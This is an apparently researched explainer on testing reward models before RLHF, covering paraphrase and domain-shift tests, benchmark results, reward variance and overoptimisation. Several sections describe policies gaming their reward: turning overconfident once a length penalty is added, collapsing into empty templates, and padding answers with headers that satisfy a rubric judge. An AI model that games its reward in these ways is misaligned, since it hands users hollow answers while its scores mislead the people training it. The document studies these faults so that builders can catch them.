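Removing one shortcut can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty during reinforcement learning. The policy gave shorter responses, as intended, but also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. If confident wording also earns reward, a policy may rely on it more once longer responses no longer increase its reward.

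Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a substitution and an overcorrection can have the same ranking accuracy and win rates on a fixed set of audit responses. Even an auditor who knows the true reward may be unable to distinguish them, because the policy goes on to write responses that the audit set doesn't contain. Builders should therefore track features they did not try to correct, such as confidence and agreement with the user, in the policy's responses during training.

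For a reward model already in use, a probe is the easiest correction to try, provided the feature is simple and the builder tests several values of α. For a new reward model, DynaCF has the best evidence of improving results on hard pairs without worsening them on easy ones. Counterfactual pairs suit features such as vagueness, which simple rules can't remove from a response. In each case, the builder should first compare the reward model's preferences with people's on a hundred or more rewritten pairs, because some newer reward models already penalise length too much.

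## Testing a reward model before a policy is trained on it

A reward model that ranks three quarters of held-out pairs correctly may reverse its preferences when the same answers are reworded. Developers can find such faults with a few sets of test pairs, using a small fraction of the compute that reinforcement learning needs. Predicting how good the resulting policy will be is harder, because its responses grow less like the test responses during training.

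### A test procedure

1. Hold out in-distribution pairs. Split the data by prompt, so that no test problem or reference solution also occurs in training. If the dataset records who made each comparison, keep all of one person's pairs on the same side of the split.
2. Paraphrase both responses in each held-out pair, and translate both if users write in other languages. Rewording only one response would leave the other recognisable from its familiar wording. One language model should rewrite both, since two writers would leave different traces of style.
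3. Hold out a whole domain. Train once without any code pairs, for example, and test on code. Repeat this with another domain, then put all the pairs back for the final training run.
4. Change the style and keep the content. Write a correct and an incorrect answer to each prompt, each in a plain and a heavily formatted version, and compare every correct version with every incorrect one.
5. Run all the candidate reward models on the same pairs, and read the pairs on which they disagree.

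Accuracy alone can mislead when a reward model is tested on paraphrases. If accuracy is 75% both before and after rewording, the ranking may have changed on anywhere from none to half of the pairs, because new errors can replace old ones. A builder should therefore also count the pairs whose ranking changed. Someone also has to read a sample of the rewritten pairs to check that they keep their meaning. Wu and colleagues note that their machine-written paraphrases were not strictly guaranteed to be equivalent in meaning, although small manual checks found them reasonable.

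### Sampling error

If a reward model has accuracy p on n independent pairs, the standard error of that accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 70% accuracy on 1,000 pairs, that is √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000) = 0.0145, or about 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 73%. If the 1,000 pairs cover ten domains equally, each domain's accuracy has a standard error of 4.6 points.

Comparing two reward models pair by pair gives a more precise answer than comparing their overall accuracies. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, model A ranks 700 correctly and model B ranks 670 correctly. Only A is right on 115 pairs, and only B is right on 85. The standard error of A's 3-point lead is about √(115 + 85)/1,000, or 1.4 points, so the lead is just over two standard errors. If the two accuracies were treated as independent, the standard error would be 2.1 points and the same lead would look like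 noise.

Paraphrases of one pair are not independent tests. Three versions each of 1,000 pairs give 3,000 judgements, but if the errors on versions of the same pair have a correlation of 0.6, those judgements provide only as much information as about 1,360 independent ones. When the best of ten candidate reward models is chosen by a noisy score, its score is probably too high, so it needs a second test on fresh pairs.

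### Reading the results

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Far below 50% on paraphrases | Rewards depend on particular tokens | Each token's contribution to the reward |
| High on original wording, near 50% on paraphrases | The model recognises training text | Prompts or solutions shared with the training set |
| Near 50% on a new domain | Little of what the model learned applies there | Accuracy on each subset, then labelled pairs from that domain |
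| Far below 50% on a new domain | A surface feature favours the wrong response there | Length and format of chosen and rejected responses |
| High when the correct answer is formatted, low when the wrong one is | Reliance on style | People's preferences on the same rewritten pairs |
| Same accuracy after rewording, but many changed rankings | Rewards too close together | Reward margins on the changed pairs |

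A reward model with accuracy well below 50% is consistently ranking the wrong response higher, whereas one near 50% may only be guessing. With 200 pairs, guessing has a standard error of 3.5 points, so 47% is compatible with guessing and 40% very probably isn't. Reversing the sign of the rewards would not fix the implicit reward models that scored about 2% on reworded statements of agreement, because it would also reverse their correct rankings of the original wording.

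A reward model can also score near 50% because it does well on some kinds of pairs and badly on others. A model that ranks every short-answer pair correctly and every long-answer pair incorrectly would score 50% on an equal mixture of the two. It would need a correction for length more than new training data.

### What public benchmarks isolate

Public benchmarks cover parts of this procedure. reWordBench, by Wu and colleagues, covers wording by making small edits to RewardBench pairs, and these edits should not change the correct ranking. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes three families of edits in the benchmark, including one aimed at artefacts of the code, mathematics and safety pairs. Because the underlying questions are the same, a drop in accuracy from RewardBench to reWordBench measures sensitivity to the edits.

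For style, the gap between RM-Bench's easy and hard pairs shows how much a reward model relies on attractive presentation.

RewardBench 2 tests several skills on prompts that reward model developers are unlikely to have seen. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from people's unpublished conversations with chatbots. Malik and colleagues checked for overlap with twenty common tests of language models and found none. Shared prompts could have made a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 seem to predict a policy's scores on those tests better than it does.

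Leading models score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The RewardBench 2 score is the unweighted average of six categories, although one has 495 prompts and another only 102. The best model overall scored 66.3% on the 160 prompts that test exact instructions, with a standard error of 3.7 points.

The smallest category, Ties, tests reward margins as well as order. Its questions have many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model might give "red" 4.0, "green" 1.0 and "brown" 0.5. Both correct answers beat the wrong one, but red leads green by 3.0, while green leads brown by only 0.5. The category's score penalises this pattern, which would give a policy trained on these rewards a stronger signal to prefer red to green than to avoid a wrong answer.

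### RMGAP and requests for different styles

Most benchmarks score reward models as if one response were better for everybody. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, May 2026) tests whether a reward model changes its ranking when the user asks for something different. The benchmark has 1,097 instances: 397 in chat, 253 in writing, 225 in reasoning and 222 in safety.

For each instance, language models wrote four responses to the same task, differing in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A model then wrote four requests, each of which makes one of the responses the most suitable. In one instance, a short formal definition of armed robbery suits someone drafting legal documents, and a long casual explanation suits someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers. Each request also has two paraphrases, for a total of 13,164 prompts.

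In this design, a reward model can't beat chance by favouring length, a common shortcut. Each response is the right choice for one request and a wrong choice for the other three, so a model that ignores the request and always prefers the longest response would rank exactly 50% of pairs correctly and pick the right response out of four 25% of the time.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The next table gives results in per cent. Consistency is the share of requests for which a reward model ranks all four responses in the same order under all three phrasings.

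| Model | How it judges | Pairs | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Linear head | 69.97 | 49.16 | 57.95 |
| Qwen3-235B | Writes a ranking of all four | 69.77 | 49.27 | 16.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Writes a ranking of all four | 67.83 | 46.75 | 10.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Probability of Yes | 66.81 | 43.82 | 34.58 |
| Qwen3-235B | Writes a score from 1 to 10 | 58.08 | 34.61 | 40.01 |

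The highest scores, 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on best of four, come from different models. The top two models score too closely on both measures for the benchmark to tell them apart, although one has about thirty times as many parameters as the other.

Zhou and Li also compared two models built on the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 backbone. The explicit reward model ranked 62.68% of pairs correctly and the DPO model 55.38%. When choosing the best of four responses, they scored 39.26% and 31.07%. The DPO model did only slightly better than a model that ignores the request. The task requires a harder kind of generalisation than rewording does, because the reward has to depend on how well a response fits a particular user. RMGAP paraphrases only the requests, so it does not test the dependence on response tokens that distinguishes implicit models.

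High consistency is weak evidence of a good reward model unless accuracy is also high, because a model that ignored the request would be perfectly consistent. The two DPO models in the study reached 56% and 59% consistency but ranked only about 55% of pairs correctly. The best scalar models had similar consistency and much higher accuracy.

Part of the reason is that the designs rank responses differently. A scalar model scores each response separately on a continuous scale. Rewording the request may shift those scores, but a shift common to all four responses leaves their order unchanged, and the order changes only where two scores were already close. A judge that writes out a ranking has to choose among 24 possible orders, so a slight change in the probability of one token can rearrange the list. Zhou and Li attribute the instability to this large number of orders. They also shuffled the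 responses before presenting them to these judges, so some changes may come from the new positions rather than the new wording.

Judges that write whole-number scores often give two responses the same score, and RMGAP counts a tie as an error. This probably explains why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored just 30% on pairs, far below guessing. Counting each tie as half correct, as Razin and colleagues do, would give a fairer figure.

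The consistency measure is also strict. It counts a judge as inconsistent if the judge always picks the same winner but swaps the third and fourth responses, although this wouldn't matter for best-of-n selection. Zhou and Li didn't train any policies, and language models wrote all the requests and responses. A low score on RMGAP is a good reason not to use one reward model for users with varied tastes, but it is weak evidence about a model meant only for checking mathematics.

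### Maximum-discrepancy competitions

Fixed benchmarks spend most of their labels on pairs that all good reward models rank the same way. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, from January, start with unlabelled responses and ask for a judgement only where two reward models disagree most. For reward models A and B and responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, the discrepancy is

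| [s_A(y₁) − s_A(y₂)] − [s_B(y₁) − s_B(y₂)] |,

where s is a model's reward rescaled so that its lowest score in the whole dataset is 0 and its highest is 1. If A scores the responses 0.8 and 0.3 and B scores them 0.4 and 0.7, the discrepancy is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

The test used five responses to each of 1,000 prompts, drawn from 20 language models. Ten reward models can be paired in 45 ways. For each pairing, Claude Sonnet 4 judged only the ten pairs of responses on which the two reward models disagreed most, which left 450 pairs to judge instead of 10,000. On a sample of 200 pairs, it agreed with the majority of three researchers 94.5% of the time.

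Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the highest agreement with the judge, at 91.6% of its pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest, at 24.9%, although it scored highest on RewardBench 2 (84.1%) in Malik and colleagues' comparison. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate this model's robustness.

The 24.9% comes from about 90 pairs that the researchers selected because another reward model strongly disagreed, so a model could fail on most of them and still do well on typical pairs. The rescaling may also affect which pairs they select. If a model gives one response an extreme reward of 100 while the rest lie between −10 and 10, a gap of 10 rescales to 0.09 instead of 0.5. That model's preferences then have little effect on the selection, which mostly picks pairs where the other model's preferences are most extreme.

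Some of the disagreements are matters of taste. In one case, a user asks what happens if one lemming jumps off a cliff. Both responses explain that mass suicide by lemmings is a myth, and the judge prefers the more comprehensive one.

The selected pairs are useful for finding faults in reward models. Luo and colleagues noticed that some preferred short answers even when the question needed a detailed one. They also fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 such pairs and reported that its RewardBench 2 score rose from 56.8% to 59.9%, though their six category scores after fine-tuning average 58.0%. Scores rose by 7.1 points on ties and 4.5 on mathematics, but fell by 5.4 on staying on topic.

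A builder with two candidate reward models can apply the same selection method to responses from the intended policy and judge fifty pairs by hand. This method can't find errors that both candidates share, so it works best when they were trained from different starting models and on different data.

### Whether higher scores mean better policies

Developers use benchmark scores to choose a reward model. The scores help with best-of-n selection but have been much less reliable for reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies.

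Reward models with similar benchmark scores can produce policies that perform very differently. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same Qwen3-8B policy under the same conditions with two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had comparable scores on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on general, science, code and instruction-following tests, but the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

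*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate significantly more strongly with policy quality than those of other benchmarks, for both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. The benchmark tests how well reward models fit individual users' preferences, so this advantage may not extend to other uses.

Rare faults are one reason why accuracy predicts so little. Suppose one in 1,000 of a policy's responses is an empty template that the reward model scores above any other response. About 0.2% of random test pairs contain a template, so the fault lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, far less than the sampling error. Best-of-4 selection picks a template for 0.4% of prompts, but best-of-1,000 picks one for 63%. Reinforcement learning makes the template more likely with every update, until the policy produces almost nothing else.

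### Reward variance

Reward models can also be too timid to teach a policy quickly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the variance of the rewards that a policy's own responses to a prompt receive. This equals

½ × the average of [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]²,

over pairs of responses y and y′ sampled independently from the policy. Variance is therefore half the average squared reward margin on the policy's own responses.

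If a policy gives two responses equal probability and their rewards are 1 and 0, the reward variance is 0.25. If the rewards are 0.51 and 0.49, the variance is 0.0001. Ranking accuracy is perfect in both cases, but the gradient that moves the policy towards the better response is fifty times smaller in the second. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this lower bound ten times larger. The result holds for both the true reward and the reward model's own reward.

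Multiplying every reward by fifty would restore the gradient in the example, so reward models have to be on the same scale before they are compared. Rescaling doesn't help a model whose scores barely differ among the policy's likely responses to one prompt but vary widely between prompts or on responses the policy never writes.

To test the theory, they trained five reward models for a Pythia-2.8B policy, varying the share of training prompts whose pairs came from the policy rather than from UltraFeedback. A stronger reward model labelled all the pairs and served as the true reward. They also made a reward model that ranks every pair as the true reward does but gives scores that are closer together.

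| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

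The reward model with perfect accuracy improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones did. During the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

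These correlations come from very few reward models, and one of them, which is perfectly accurate but has squeezed scores, lowers the correlation with accuracy. Razin and colleagues say the relationship can differ with other reward models. Accuracy also matters more as training continues. In longer runs with imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment, which used public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own reward but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate.

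The same reward model can give rewards with high variance for one policy and low variance for another, so builders have to measure the variance on their own policy. They can sample ten responses to each of a few hundred prompts, divide the rewards by their overall standard deviation, compute the variance for each prompt, and average the results. By labelling some of these responses, they can also test the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own writing. In the experiments, reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's responses worked poorly for training and tended to reward bad responses.

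None of this applies to best-of-n selection, which depends only on the order of the rewards.

### Margins of explicit and implicit models

Explicit reward models have larger margins than implicit ones. Razin and colleagues compared the two types, measuring the margin as the absolute difference between the rewards of the two responses in each test pair, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards on that dataset. The table gives the average margins after training on chat.

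| Test condition | Explicit margin | Implicit margin |
|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 1.014 | 0.813 |
| Token-level shift | 0.976 | 0.763 |
| Domain shift | 0.807 | 0.726 |

If the margins have similarly shaped distributions, a ratio of 1.014 to 0.813 means the explicit models' squared margins are about 56% larger on average. Policies should therefore learn faster from the explicit models. However, these margins were measured on test pairs, and a policy's own responses to a prompt may be more alike than the responses in those pairs.

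An absolute margin also ignores which response the model prefers, so it can be large when the model prefers the wrong one. Under domain shift, the explicit models had larger margins and lower accuracy, so a policy trained on their rewards might learn the wrong behaviour faster. Margins are worth comparing only between reward models with similar accuracy.

### Errors that do no harm

Ranking accuracy counts every error equally, although some have almost no effect on training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which responses gain probability. In their simplest case, where raising one response's raw score doesn't directly change another's, the raw score of response y grows at the rate

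π(y) × [r(y) − V],

where V is the policy's average reward. A response with a below-average reward loses ground. If the average is 0.4, and the reward model wrongly gives a good response 0.1 and a bad one 0.2, training discourages both, and their order hardly matters. Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes also have little effect, because π(y) is tiny.

Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.30, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The policy's score for each response grows at a rate equal to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This rate is 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre response and 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the best one, so the policy first concentrates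 on the mediocre response and may stay there for a long time. If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre response −1, only the best response's score grows.

Shang and colleagues turned this into a modified accuracy measure, which does not count a misranked pair as an error if the rejected response's reward is below the policy's average. They trained four small policies with 13 reward models each and checked whether the measure predicted the gain in true reward. It usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Weighting pairs by how likely the policy was to write the responses did not help consistently.

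Accuracy tests are therefore useful for rejecting reward models with clear faults, but not for choosing between two whose accuracy differs by a few points. Briefly training a policy with each remaining candidate gives better evidence, provided the results are judged independently of the reward model.

### Overoptimisation

A reward model that passes every test can still fail later in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2022, as *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recounts, that when a policy trains against a learned reward model, the policy's score from a better judge rises and then falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

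The study by Yang and colleagues, from August 2026, finds the same pattern with a newer kind of reward. For each prompt, a language model checks the response against a list of criteria, called a rubric. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k,

where w_k is the weight of criterion k, and s_k is 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. GPT-4o mini judged the responses during training. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, also scored the policy's responses to prompts from a different benchmark.

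With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy and medical prompts, the training judge's score and the stronger judge's score both rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score on the same responses climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science prompts, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

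The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a constant bias in either judge would not explain why one curve falls while the other rises. The responses also got worse. Late in training, they were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria such as good organisation but add little content. On science, every late response reached the length limit.

Yang and colleagues try to prevent this by leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. They score all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then no longer earns a reward every time. Suppose one response leads its group by 1 point on a single criterion, and another leads by 0.25 on each of four equally weighted criteria. If half of the criteria are dropped independently, both have an expected lead of 0.5 before normalisation.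 The standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so broad improvement gives the policy a steadier signal. The researchers present this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

The table gives the stronger judge's scores in per cent for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
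|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. Gains were smaller or absent in some runs with smaller policies, and each condition had only one run. Dropping similar criteria together helped more, because otherwise a near-copy of a dropped criterion could keep rewarding the same trick. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses made the medical results worse than leaving the criteria unchanged.

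The reward on the training prompts would not have revealed the problem. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, it was 98.0% on medical prompts without dropout and 97.6% with half of the criteria dropped.

The peaks also suggest a simpler remedy, which is to keep the best checkpoint. On science, the undefended policy's best checkpoint scored 67.5%, ten points above the best dropout run's late-training average. A builder who can occasionally get judgements from a stronger model of another family gains more this way than by training on with dropout. With 30 checkpoints to choose from, the judge's errors will slightly inflate the winner's score, so people should compare its responses with those of an earlier checkpoint before anyone deploys it.
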